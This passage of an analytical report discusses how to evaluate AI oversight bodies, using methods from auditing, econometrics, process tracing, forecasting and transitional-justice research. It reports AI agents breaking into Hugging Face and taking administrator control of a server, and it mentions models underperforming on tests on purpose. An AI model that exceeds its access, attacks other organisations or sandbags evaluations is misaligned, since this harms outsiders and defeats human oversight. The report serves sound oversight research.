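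AI auditors may be less likely to make up figures, because there are only six companies, the public is watching them, and an auditor in a small market has a reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets give auditors better incentives, but say recent American experience shows this is not enough without oversight. An AI auditor can also please a client in subtler ways, such as agreeing to a narrow scope or running a weak test.

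The Gujarat reform could be adapted for AI. The six companies would pay fixed fees into a pool, and a third party would assign the auditors. Each assignment might last three years, because learning a developer's systems takes time and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms for complex settings of this kind. A second auditor would repeat a random fifth of the tests. Outside assignment would also relieve the pressure METR felt in the Hugging Face investigation, because the auditor wouldn't depend on the company for its next invitation.

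Back-checks only work on claims that someone else can measure again. A developer would have to preserve the exact model, safeguards and test set that the auditor used. Even then, results will differ by chance. If an auditor reports that a monitor caught 95 of 100 staged attacks and the back-check finds 88, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. A run of gaps that all favour the company would be much harder to attribute to chance. An opinion that a company's governance is "adequate" can't be back-checked, which is a good reason to make auditors report specific tests.

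Random back-checks are better at catching routine falsification than a single important lie. If an auditor submits 50 results and falsifies 29% of them, ten random back-checks have about a 97% chance of including at least one false result. If it falsifies only the most serious result, the chance is 20%. The checker should therefore always repeat the few tests that matter most and choose the others at random.

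Honest audits changed conduct in Gujarat because the regulator could close a plant. The Accord has no clear penalties, so the same reform might produce accurate reports that companies can ignore. Board committees, insurers or customers would have to press companies to act on the findings.

### Second teams and the faults nobody found

A back-check repeats what the first auditor did, so it can't reveal faults where that auditor never looked. To find those, a second team has to redo the whole audit without seeing the first report. When New York's Comptroller reviewed a set of hiring-software audits that the city had already examined, his staff found at least 17 potential problems where the city had found one.

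A second team helps most if it works differently from the first. In AuditBench, the agent with only ordinary chat found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17. The agent with the file of earlier conversations found the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the habit of agreeing in 41. Two runs with chat alone would catch the habit at most 46% of the time, whereas one run with each method would catch it about 74% of the time, assuming the runs are independent.

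Two teams' lists also give an estimate of how many faults both missed, much as outside researchers' findings can show what share of incidents companies report. Ecologists use the same method to count animals, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If the first team finds n₁ faults, the second finds n₂, and m faults are on both lists, then

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

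Suppose the teams find 12 and 10 faults, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so its own 10 should be about half of all that exist, which puts the total at about 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about 4 remain unseen. With numbers this small, though, the 95% interval for the total runs from 16 to about 40.

As with incident reports, this works only if the two lists are independent, and in practice some faults are easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are 50 faults. Ten are obvious, and each team has an 80% chance of finding each one. The other 40 are subtle, and each team has a 10% chance of finding each one. On average, each team will find 12 faults, with about 7 in common, and the formula will give a total of about 21. The teams will think about 4 faults remain when there are actually about 33.

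The estimate is also too low if one team sees the other's notes, or if both use the same AI model to read the logs and miss the faults it misses. It is too high if the teams divide the work, with one looking mainly at cybersecurity and the other at biology, because that reduces the overlap. Underestimates are probably more common, so the result is best read as a minimum. Planted faults can help to check whether the teams' findings are independent. If one team finds 8 of 10 planted faults and the other finds 7, independent teams would have 5.6 in common on average. If the overlap is consistently higher over several tests, the teams tend to miss the same faults.

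### Can a reader trust an institute's results?

Evaluation institutes produce scores, so the simplest check is whether two of them get the same score for the same model. In November 2024 an international network of public AI institutes ran its first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model, and its members reported that seemingly minor differences in method could affect the results. A joint report is evidence of agreement only if the institutes ran the same test separately and published both scores. Agreement doesn't prove that the scores are right, because a model could deliberately underperform on both tests.

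A reader also needs to know how an institute got its result. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) lists what an evaluation report should disclose, based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. It also scores 20 reports on frontier AI from 2023 to 2025, giving each point 0 if the report has no information on it, 1 if the information is minimal and 2 if it is comprehensive.

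| Part of the audit card | What the report should disclose | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The scope and goal of the test, and when its findings expire | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure and what the scores mean | 1.15 |
| Access | Which version of the model the evaluators could use, and how much time, money and computing power they had | 0.35 |
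| Integrity | Who chose and paid the evaluators, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
| Review | Whether anyone independent checked the work, and how to request a correction | 1.10 |

Reports should also justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations. The two lowest scores are for disclosing who pays the auditor and what the auditor can see, the conditions that mattered most in Gujarat and in METR's investigation. Two joint reports by the British and American institutes averaged 1.25 across the whole card, well above the overall average of 0.86, but got 0 for integrity. METR has since published its terms with OpenAI and described the company's redactions, so fuller disclosure is possible. The scores measure only disclosure, so an evaluator could fill in every part of the card and still do poor work or lie. But outsiders can investigate a false statement about a conflict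 of interest much more easily than a conflict that was never disclosed.

Good evaluators also state the limits of their tests. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of a skilled person's work) that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Without that warning, a reader might conclude that a model scoring 40 hours was twice as capable as one scoring 20, although the test can't reliably distinguish models in that range.

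A test can also leave out something that readers assume it covers. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, it said it wanted to know which harmful actions the models might attempt in simulated, high-stakes situations. It did not try to estimate how often such situations arise in real use or whether the attempts would succeed, so the results were not a forecast of harm.

None of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues examined gave criteria for when its findings would become obsolete. An institute could easily add them, for example by stating that a result expires when the developer retrains the model, changes its safeguards or gives it new tools. Developers do these things so often that many published results may already describe systems no longer in use.

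## How can we estimate what would have happened without the body?

An auditor could find every planted fault and still make no difference if the developer would have found and fixed its real faults anyway. To measure the difference an auditor makes, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without it. The Gujarat researchers chose by lottery which industrial plants got the reformed audit system, so they could estimate this from the plants that kept the old one.

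Random assignment can't be used to evaluate a national incident board, because a country either has a board or doesn't. An audit body could choose which developers to audit by lottery, but there are few developers. Suppose it drew three of the six companies in the White House Accord. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so if auditing did nothing, the three audited companies would still have the three best records one time in 20, and the three worst one time in 20. Even the most lopsided result would therefore occur by chance 10% of the time, so no result could pass the usual two-sided 5% test. The other three companies could also read whatever the auditor published and fix the same faults.

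To estimate what would have happened without the body, evaluators can compare places that created such bodies at different times, trace the causes of a single decision, weigh the body against other contributing causes, or compare events with forecasts recorded beforehand. The body can also randomize small parts of its own work.

### Comparing places and dates

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a place that created a body or law with the change over the same period in a place that did not. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is a natural candidate for this method. An evaluator could count the organisations in New York that AI agents break into before and after that date, do the same in a similar state without such a law, and compare the two changes.

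| | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Comparison state | 8 | 7 | −1 |

The estimated effect is −4 − (−1) = −3, or three break-ins prevented. The evaluator subtracts the comparison state's change because something other than the law, such as better security software, probably reduced break-ins in both states.

The estimate is right only if four things hold:

1. Without the law, New York's figures would have changed by as much as the comparison state's. Evaluators usually check whether the two moved together in earlier years.
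2. Developers did not start complying early. If they tightened their controls during 2026, the starting figure is already too low and the law looks less effective than it is.
3. Both states record break-ins in the same way. New York's new reporting duty could uncover more of them there, so the evaluator needs a count from another source.
4. The law has no effect in the comparison state.

Each of the four counts also varies by chance. Under the Poisson model, the 95% interval around the estimate of three break-ins prevented runs from about 14 prevented to eight caused.

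The fourth condition is the hardest to meet for frontier AI, because the same few developers operate in every state. Suppose New York's law leads them to close an open route to the internet in every state. Break-ins in the comparison state then fall from eight to four, when they would have fallen only to seven without the law. The law has prevented three break-ins in each state, but the estimated effect is −4 − (−4) = 0.

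California complicates the estimate because its law has covered large developers since January 2026. By 2027, a study of New York can measure only what New York's law adds to California's, such as the 72-hour deadline. If the effect of California's law is still growing, California is also a poor comparison state, because its falling figures would make New York's law look weak. The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that the standard regression for laws with different start dates includes comparisons of this kind.

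The states that pass AI laws also differ from those that don't, so comparing them introduces a selection effect. Utah's frontier AI bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House declared its opposition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Utah is therefore a better comparison than a state where nobody wanted a law, because outside politics decided the outcome. But Utah is small, and the bill's sponsor plans to try again. Other laws can also distort the comparison. States enacted 131 AI bills in 2025 alone, according to a trade group's count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so an evaluator has to check what else changed in each state that year.

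### Building a comparison from several places

If no single state resembles the one with the law, an evaluator can combine several, a method called synthetic control. Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller applied it in 2010 to Proposition 99, a Californian cigarette tax and anti-smoking programme that voters approved in 1988. They worked as follows:

1. They collected cigarette sales per person since 1970 for California and for 38 states without a similar programme.
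2. They weighted the 38 states so that the weighted average matched California as closely as possible up to 1988. Utah and Nevada received the most weight, and most states received none.
3. They followed this "synthetic California" after 1988. By 2000, Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs a year per person than it predicted.
4. They repeated the exercise for each of the other 38 states as if it had passed the programme. Relative to how well each match had fitted beforehand, California's gap was the largest of the 39. If the programme had no effect, the chance of that would be 1 in 39, or 2.6%.

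The match was convincing because it held for 19 years before the programme began. Official records of AI incidents go back less than a year, and several states could match New York by luck over so short a period. The last step also needs many unaffected places. If an evaluator compared the European Union with nine other jurisdictions, the EU would have a 10% chance of showing the largest gap even if its oversight body had no effect.

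Both methods work better for rules about how local organisations use AI than for rules about frontier developers. Each state has many hospitals, and a hospital in one state doesn't usually change its scheduling software because a neighbouring state has started to inspect its own hospitals.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress could make comparisons between states impossible through pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. The main attempts so far have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would be a statute, and its original version would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as incident reporting.

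If courts decided that the word "new" spared existing laws, California and New York could keep theirs, but no other state could pass one, so evaluators would have no further start dates to compare. If courts decided otherwise, evaluators would lose both the existing laws and the data from state incident reports.

Representative Trahan's later version would override only weaker state laws. Every state without a law would come under the federal rules on the same day, so none could serve as an untreated comparison group. But states whose own rules were already stricter would change little, so evaluators could compare the other states with them. This would measure the effect of raising the weaker states to the federal minimum, though developers that operate nationwide would make this comparison less clear too.

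In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator behind the failed bill, calls the states "laboratories of democracy" and says a three-year bar on their laws would last "a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, answered that companies operating nationwide need one consistent standard. Fiefia's argument is good for rules on school or hospital software, but it is weaker for frontier developers, because fifty states would be observing the same few companies. A state can still try a reporting form or a deadline and see whether it works, even if nobody can measure its effect on incidents.

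The Act would also keep state rules for organisations that use AI, protections for minors, and state procurement rules, so the most promising comparisons might remain possible even under the original version.

### Tracing the causes of one decision

Process tracing needs no comparison group. An evaluator takes a claim about one case, such as "the board's recommendation made this developer close the route", and considers how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four kinds of test in 1997. The table gives an example of each, using invented probabilities and starting from an even chance that the claim is true.

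| Test | Evidence | Chance of evidence if claim is true | Chance if false | Belief if found | Belief if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The developer's engineers attended the board's briefing | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | The recommendation arrived before the developer closed the route | 98% | 50% | 66% | 4% |
| Smoking gun | A manager's email orders the closure because of the board's report | 30% | 1% | 97% | 41% |
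| Doubly decisive | The developer logs a reason for every change, and the log names the recommendation | 95% | 2% | 98% | 5% |

A claim that the body caused a change is plausible only if it passes a hoop test, such as whether the change came after the body's recommendation. Passing doesn't prove much, since many things happen after a recommendation without being caused by it. A smoking gun, such as an email in which a manager attributes the change to the recommendation, nearly proves the claim. Most managers don't write such emails, so not finding one means little.

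The arithmetic is Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if true / chance if false)

If the claim starts at 50%, the odds are 1 to 1. Evidence that is three times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false raises them to 3 to 1, or 75%. A second piece of equal strength raises them to 9 to 1, or 90%, but only if the two are independent. Two newspapers quoting the same company spokesman are not independent, so they count as one piece of evidence.

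The result is only as reliable as the probabilities, which are judgements. Evaluators often underestimate how likely the same evidence would be under a rival explanation. The company also decides which documents exist and who sees them. An evaluator can reduce these problems by writing down the rival explanations and the probabilities before looking at the evidence.

### Did outside investigators change OpenAI's conduct?

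After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some of its training, and METR and Redwood Research investigated how the agents had behaved. An observer could easily credit the investigators with the pause. The dates of these events come from OpenAI's posts and technical report and METR's report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alarm; OpenAI begins stopping the test runs and links them to the breach |
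| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role and says it is imposing strict controls that slow its research |
| 29–31 July | The investigators reach an agreement with OpenAI and make their first visit |
| 5–6 August | Second visit, after a first private report |
| 7 August | OpenAI decides that Astra, an upcoming model, may have critical hacking ability |
| 15–16 August | Third visit, after a second private report |
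| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause and says its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the investigators publish separate reports |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |

The published reports can't have caused a pause that OpenAI had announced eight days earlier, but private findings might have, depending on when the pause began. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the announcement of 18 August, describes the two-week pause in the past tense but gives no start date. If the two weeks were over by then, the pause began no later than 4 August. It presumably began no earlier than 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach. The investigators could have influenced it only if it began between 29 July and 4 August, the last seven of those 16 days.

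The claim that they did so barely passes this hoop test. They also knew little at that stage. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said they learned how the agents had organised themselves only on their last day at OpenAI, in mid-August, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

Two more pieces of evidence count against the claim. In its announcement, OpenAI attributes the slowdown to the breach and to early signs of Astra's hacking ability, and doesn't mention outside investigators. OpenAI had also acted before the investigators arrived. It says that immediately after the incident, it paused runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access.

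Suppose we start with a 50% probability that, without the investigators, OpenAI would have paused later, for less time or not at all. If that claim were true, there might be a 50% chance that OpenAI would still leave the investigators out of its explanation, compared with perhaps 95% if it were false. OpenAI's earlier action might also be half as likely if it had needed outsiders to persuade it. Together, these reduce the odds to 0.5/0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.26 to 1, which is a probability of 21%. Starting at 20% would give about 6%. These figures are rough, but they would have to be quite different to make the claim likely.

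The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic have possible explanations that don't involve the investigators. On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details from OpenAI. In September Fortune (2026) reported that some in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which both companies had endorsed. Anthropic had paused some work when METR's review of the company's incidents had only just been announced, so a developer can evidently pause without waiting for outside findings.

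OpenAI's own explanation has a timing problem too. If the two-week pause was over by 18 August, it must have begun by 4 August, at least three days before OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical abilities. Earlier hints could still have contributed, but the Astra finding probably better explains why the largest run stayed on hold.

An earlier episode gives some idea of how OpenAI responded without outside attention. On 5 July it found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a software server in its research environment. According to OpenAI's technical report, it took the server offline, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. After the Hugging Face breach, restrictions lasted for weeks. The comparison is imperfect because the second breach was more severe, harmed another company and became public all at once. Still, it suggests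 that publicity or harm to an outsider mattered, and both came before the investigators were involved.

The investigators' effect on what OpenAI knew is much easier to establish. They used a test with random messages to show that OpenAI's early transcripts were incomplete, and they noted the gap in their second private report. OpenAI then assembled a far more complete set and invited them back to study it. This sequence is close to conclusive evidence of their effect. OpenAI also says that their assessment informed its own analysis.

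It is less clear whether this knowledge changed OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI credits outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, with helping to identify changes to its technology and procedures, and says they were involved from the early days of its response (OpenAI, 2026). This account makes CrowdStrike a more likely source of the fixes than METR, but it comes from OpenAI itself.

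The restart on 28 August, two days after the reports, is weak evidence that the investigators affected its timing. OpenAI may have waited for their findings, or it may have finished its work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the restart followed the new safety and security requirements. The order that began the pause, the first private report and the decision to restart would settle most of this. An incident board with subpoena power could obtain all three documents, while an outsider could at least ask OpenAI for the start date.

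If a company's change began before the body started work, that would not completely rule out an effect, because companies may change their practices when they expect scrutiny. Process tracing can miss this influence unless the evaluator includes it in the claim from the start.

### Weighing the body against other causes

Most decisions have several causes, and an evaluator may reasonably doubt that any of them deserves sole credit. John Mayne, a Canadian evaluation specialist, developed contribution analysis for this situation around 2000. The evaluator

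1. states the change to be explained and the other things that might have caused it;
2. writes a theory of change, including the assumptions and risks at each step;
3. gathers the existing evidence for each step and for the rival causes;
4. writes an account of how the body contributed, and marks its weak points;
5. collects more evidence on those points;
6. revises the account, or gives it up.

Mayne's later work draws on an idea of causation from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who used the example of a house fire. A short circuit can burn down a house only if there is flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. Together these conditions are enough, but the flammable material and lack of a sprinkler would not have started a fire without the short circuit. The short circuit is a necessary part of a sufficient set of causes, even though another set, such as an arsonist with petrol,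 could also have burned the house down.

An oversight body can contribute in the same way. In OpenAI's search for transcripts, the set included the investigators' random test, the company's willingness to search again and enough staff time to do it. Without the test, OpenAI would probably have kept believing that its first search was adequate, so the investigators were a necessary part of the set. The breach and the public reaction were probably enough to cause the training pause without the investigators.

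The method gives odd results when an outcome has more causes than it needed. Suppose either a board's recommendation or an insurer's demand would have been enough to make a developer close a route. Neither was necessary, so a strict reading gives credit to neither. The evaluator then has to trace which one the developer acted on, and report that the other would have been enough.

Contribution analysis can also be biased in the body's favour. A body's staff usually help to write its theory of change, and the people the evaluator interviews may remember the body's part better than the insurer's. One remedy is to have a critic of the body write the best account in which it made no difference, and then look for evidence that fits only one of the two accounts. Even a convincing result supports only a judgement that the body helped, not an estimate of how many incidents it prevented.

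### Forecasts recorded in advance

Forecasts can supply a number. Before a body starts work, an evaluator asks forecasters for the chance of some event if the body exists and the chance if it doesn't. The difference is their estimate of its effect. The procedure is simple:

1. Define an event, a deadline and who will decide whether it happened, for example "by 31 December 2027, a government agency confirms that a frontier developer's agent broke into another organisation".
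2. Collect both conditional forecasts and publish them with a date.
3. When the deadline passes, score the forecast whose condition came true and cancel the other.

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For example, a forecaster might give a 20% chance of a break-in with a board and 30% without one. If Congress then creates the board and no break-in occurs, the score is 0.2² = 0.04. The 30% forecast gets no score, although it is the counterfactual estimate the evaluator needs. The only reason to trust it is the forecaster's record on other questions.

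A conditional forecast can also mislead even when it is accurate, because Congress is more likely to create a board when AI looks dangerous. Suppose next year is equally likely to be dangerous or calm, and a board would halve the chance of a serious incident in either case.

| | Chance that Congress creates a board | Chance of incident without board | Chance of incident with board |
|---|---|---|---|
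| Dangerous year | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Calm year | 20% | 10% | 5% |

Imagine a board that would halve the chance of an incident, from 40% to 20% in a dangerous year and from 10% to 5% in a safe one. If Congress creates the board, the year is 80% likely to be dangerous, and the chance of an incident is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%. If it doesn't, the year is 20% likely to be dangerous, and the chance is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%. Perfect forecasters would give these figures, so the board would seem to make incidents slightly more likely. Asking for the forecasts just before a close vote reduces the problem, because forecasters then know the same facts about the danger whichever way the vote goes.

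The evidence on forecasting accuracy is encouraging for ordinary events and poor for rare ones. In tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that some people forecast world events consistently better than others, and that training and teamwork helped. Most of the tournament questions resolved within about a year, so the researchers could score many forecasts.

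In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that covered much rarer events. It asked experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, and months of debate did little to close the gap. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but the tournament also asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025 and experts gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. This is a reason to doubt very low estimates about AI from people with good records elsewhere, though one miss doesn't discredit a forecaster.

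When events are rare, it takes many forecasts to show which forecaster is more accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 20 independent events a 1% chance and another gives each 5%. The chance that none occurs is only 2.3 times higher if the first forecaster is right. With 200 such events, the first forecaster expects two to occur and the second expects ten, a difference that is usually large enough to tell which is right.

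An evaluator will do better with common events, such as agents' blocked attempts to leave test environments, than with rare ones. Forecasters could estimate how many there would be next year if the body didn't exist, and the evaluator could compare that with the actual number after it opens. If they predicted 200 and the count was 150, the body might have prevented 50. But if the same forecasters are typically wrong by 30%, a 25% shortfall is no evidence that the body prevented any.

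### Lotteries inside a body

An oversight body can randomise much of its work even when its existence can't be randomised. Suppose an auditor is responsible for 50 controls, such as monitors, access limits and logging rules, at each of six companies, and has time to inspect half of them each year. It could choose 25 at random within each company. At the end of the year, a second team that doesn't know which controls the auditor inspected would test all 300. Because the auditor inspects half the controls at each company, careful and careless companies contribute equally to the inspected and uninspected groups.

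If 30% of the uninspected controls failed and inspection cut this to 15%, a study of that size would detect the difference almost nine times out of ten, assuming that the controls fail independently. But one bad team may cause several failures, which lowers the chance of detecting the difference. Engineers may also repair an uninspected control after seeing what the auditor found in a similar one. This improves safety but makes inspection look less useful than it is.

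This lottery measures the effect of inspecting a control once the auditor exists. It doesn't measure deterrence, because companies may look after all 300 controls when any of them could be drawn. To measure deterrence, the auditor could tell each company that one random set of controls has a 10% chance of inspection and another has a 50% chance, then compare the two sets before inspecting either. If companies neglect the first set, the threat of inspection evidently matters.

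An incident board could do something similar when it has more cases than it can investigate. With 60 qualifying incidents and staff for 20, it might always take the eight most serious and choose the other 12 at random from the remaining 52. Evaluators would then compare how often the same kind of failure recurred at the same developer within a year, for the incidents that were drawn and those that were not. A single draw would reveal only a very large effect, so the board would have to keep the same rules for several years. The worst cases should stay out of the lottery because learning from them matters more than the comparison, so the results would apply only to moderately serious incidents.

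## What did comparisons between countries show about truth commissions and trials?

A lottery can show whether an auditor's inspections work, but not whether a country benefits from having an auditor. Researchers have tried to answer that second question for transitional justice, the measures a society takes after war or dictatorship to deal with past abuses. These include trials, truth commissions, and amnesties that protect offenders from prosecution. Of these, a truth commission is the most like an incident board. It is a temporary official body that investigates a pattern of abuses, usually for six months to two years, and then publishes a report recommending reforms it can't enforce.

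Evaluators of truth commissions faced much the same difficulties as evaluators of AI oversight bodies. Supporters expected commissions to deter future abusers and strengthen democracy, while critics called them ineffective or even dangerous, since a threatened general might turn on the new government. *Uncovering the Truth* (Brahm, 2007) found little good evidence for any of these views. Only about two dozen countries had set up a commission by then, and reforms to an army or a court system take years to change how soldiers and police behave. Still, they had advantages that evaluators of frontier AI lack. They could compare about a hundred countries, and abuses such as torture were common enough to score every year.

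Brahm separates a truth commission's success, which means carrying out its mandate and publishing a report, from its impact, which means changing something in the country. Commissions in Bolivia and the Philippines closed before finishing their work, so they failed even by the easier standard of success. The comparisons between countries are all about impact.

### What the main studies found

Most of the studies measure human rights with CIRI, a dataset named for its creators, David Cingranelli and David Richards. Its coders read the annual human rights reports of the US State Department and Amnesty International. They score each government 0, 1 or 2 on each of four abuses (killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment), where 2 means no reported cases. The four scores add up to a total between 0 (worst) and 8.

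Three large studies published in 2010 disagreed about truth commissions. Wiebelhaus-Brahm's *Truth Commissions and Transitional Societies* found that human rights scores were worse after commissions. *The Justice Balance*, by Olsen, Payne and Reiter, also found that a commission on its own did harm. Kim and Sikkink's *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions for Transitional Countries* found that commissions and prosecutions both reduced repression. A fourth study from that year, by James Meernik, Angela Nichols and Kimi King, found that trials made no difference in countries leaving civil war. *The Quantitative Turn in Transitional Justice Research*, by Stewart and Wiebelhaus-Brahm (2017), compares these studies in detail, though Wiebelhaus-Brahm wrote one of them.

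Nine years later, several of the rivals published a joint analysis, Dancy, Marchesi and colleagues (2019), *Behind Bars and Bargains*.

| Study | Cases and period | Comparison | Outcome measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiebelhaus-Brahm | 28 commissions in a worldwide sample, 1980–2006 | Country by country, year by year | CIRI; civil liberties scores | Commissions: worse human rights, no effect on democracy |
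| Olsen and colleagues | 91 transitions from authoritarian rule, 1970–2004 | Scores at the transition against five and ten years later | CIRI and a five-point terror scale; democracy scores | Commissions alone: worse human rights. Trials or amnesties alone: no effect. Both together: better |
| Kim and Sikkink | 100 countries after dictatorship, civil war or independence, 1974–2004 | Country by country, year by year | CIRI | Prosecutions and commissions: less repression |
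| Meernik and colleagues | Countries after civil war, 1982–2007 | Countries with trials against those without | Human rights; return to war | Trials: no effect |
| Dancy and colleagues | 111 transitions to democracy in 89 countries, 1970–2010 | Each transition against itself over time, after matching | CIRI | Prosecutions: less violence by the state. Amnesties: better civil and political rights |

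Olsen and colleagues attribute the benefit of combining trials with amnesties to a "justice balance", in which trials hold some offenders to account and amnesties reassure others who might overthrow the new government. This is plausible but rests on few cases. *Does Transitional Justice Work?* (Olsen, Payne and Reiter, 2009) includes 19 Latin American transitions, eight of which had trials. Seven of those eight also had an amnesty, so the region offers only one example of trials without one.

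Leigh Payne and Kathryn Sikkink, who led the rival teams, then combined their data. Dancy and Sikkink (2023), in *The Data of Transitional Justice*, recall that when the teams compared their databases, about 40% of the observations did not match. The teams researched every case again from more sources. The 2019 analysis of the new data does not support the justice balance, even though Olsen, Payne and Reiter co-wrote it.

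In that analysis, ten prosecutions were associated with a CIRI score about 0.3 points higher, and ten guilty verdicts with a score about 0.6 points higher. By comparison, the outbreak of a civil war lowered the score by about 1.4 points. The standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.54 points for ten prosecutions, so the benefit could be close to zero. Each amnesty law took away about a sixth of the apparent benefit of a prosecution in a country without amnesties.

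Dancy and colleagues also tested the warning that trials provoke massacres. They found no significant rise in deadly attacks on civilians after prosecutions, but this test covered only 42 transitions and could have missed a moderate increase.

Wiebelhaus-Brahm's own results conflict. He studied South Africa, El Salvador, Chile and Uganda closely and also ran the worldwide comparison. According to the book's summary, commissions have often had "appreciable effects on human rights" in the longer term, but his statistics point to harm. Stewart and Wiebelhaus-Brahm accept that the case studies and the statistics don't fit well, and suggest that either the four countries are unrepresentative or the statistical model has weaknesses.

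### The 2010 review and later work

*State-level effects of transitional justice* (Thoms, Ron and Paris, 2010) reviewed more than 100 studies of trials and truth commissions. Only 15 compared outcomes across places or periods to judge particular measures, and seven of those were at least partly qualitative. The review found little reliable evidence that transitional justice helped or harmed countries. Many studies drew on a few famous cases such as Argentina, Chile and South Africa, and most stopped before deeper changes could have happened. Many also counted a commission as successful if it finished its work on time.

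This conclusion was about the evidence and does not show that commissions have no effect. In an earlier version from 2008, *The Effects of Transitional Justice Mechanisms*, Thoms, Ron and Paris advised governments in doubt to try pilot projects and introduce measures in phases.

The evidence on prosecutions has improved since then. Researchers now count prosecutions and verdicts, not just whether a country held any trials, and they do more to account for differences between countries. Several analyses have found a small association between prosecutions and less state violence. This association may not depend entirely on convictions, since *How Do Human Rights Prosecutions Improve Human Rights after Transition?* (Kim and Sikkink, 2012) found improvements after prosecutions more broadly. However, much of this work comes from one network of researchers, so the analyses are not independent confirmations.

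The evidence on truth commissions is still mixed. Dancy and Sikkink report that a 2022 study by Geoff Dancy and Oskar Thoms, one of the 2010 reviewers, found more voting and public assembly and less state violence in countries that had held a commission. Those countries were no more likely than others to reform their executive or their courts. These findings fit poorly with the usual theory that commissions protect people by recommending institutional reforms that are then carried out. Commissions may work through public opinion instead, or more politically active countries may be more likely to create them.

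Dancy and Sikkink argue that many critics of transitional justice compare a real commission with an ideal one, when the useful comparison is with similar countries that had none. That is good advice for judging AI bodies too. Dancy and Sikkink also conclude that states with extensive transitional justice are better off than they would otherwise be, which seems too confident given that their evidence includes no random assignment.

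### Which countries create commissions

According to Brahm, truth commissions are most likely where the old regime and its opponents are about equally strong. There, the generals may still be strong enough to keep abusing people, and the new government too weak to prosecute them. Countries with commissions could therefore do worse than others even if the commissions helped.

Suppose human rights scores rise by 1 point after a negotiated transition and by 2.5 points after a dictatorship collapses, and a truth commission adds half a point in either case. If 20 of 28 countries with commissions had negotiated transitions, their average gain is about 1.9 points. If only 20 of 60 countries without commissions had negotiated transitions, their average gain is 2 points, so commissions look slightly harmful even though they help. Comparisons can also make commissions look better than they are, because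 a government that sets one up may already intend to retrain its police.

Wiebelhaus-Brahm, like Kim and Sikkink, used two-stage models to try to separate a measure's effect from the conditions that led countries to adopt it. The first stage estimates how likely each country was to adopt the measure, and the second uses that estimate to isolate the measure's effect. The method works best with a factor that affects the outcome only by influencing adoption. Neighbours' choices influence adoption because countries copy each other, but they may also affect abuse directly. The Journalist's Resource describes research in which countries that prosecuted nobody still appeared to benefit when four or more neighbours did prosecute. If so, relying on neighbours' choices gives the wrong answer. The balance of power at the transition would be more useful, but Stewart and Wiebelhaus-Brahm note that no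 cross-national data on it existed.

Dancy and colleagues instead matched observations that were alike in four respects: earlier abuses, the share of countries in the region that had begun prosecutions, whether the old regime had collapsed, and how independent the judges were. They gave more weight to comparisons within these matched groups, and compared each country with its own record over time. They calculate that unmeasured factors would have to matter several times as much as the measured ones to reduce the effect of prosecutions to zero. This is reassuring, but it can't rule out the possibility that a reforming government prosecuted old offenders and restrained its police at the same time.

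### Different cases under the same name

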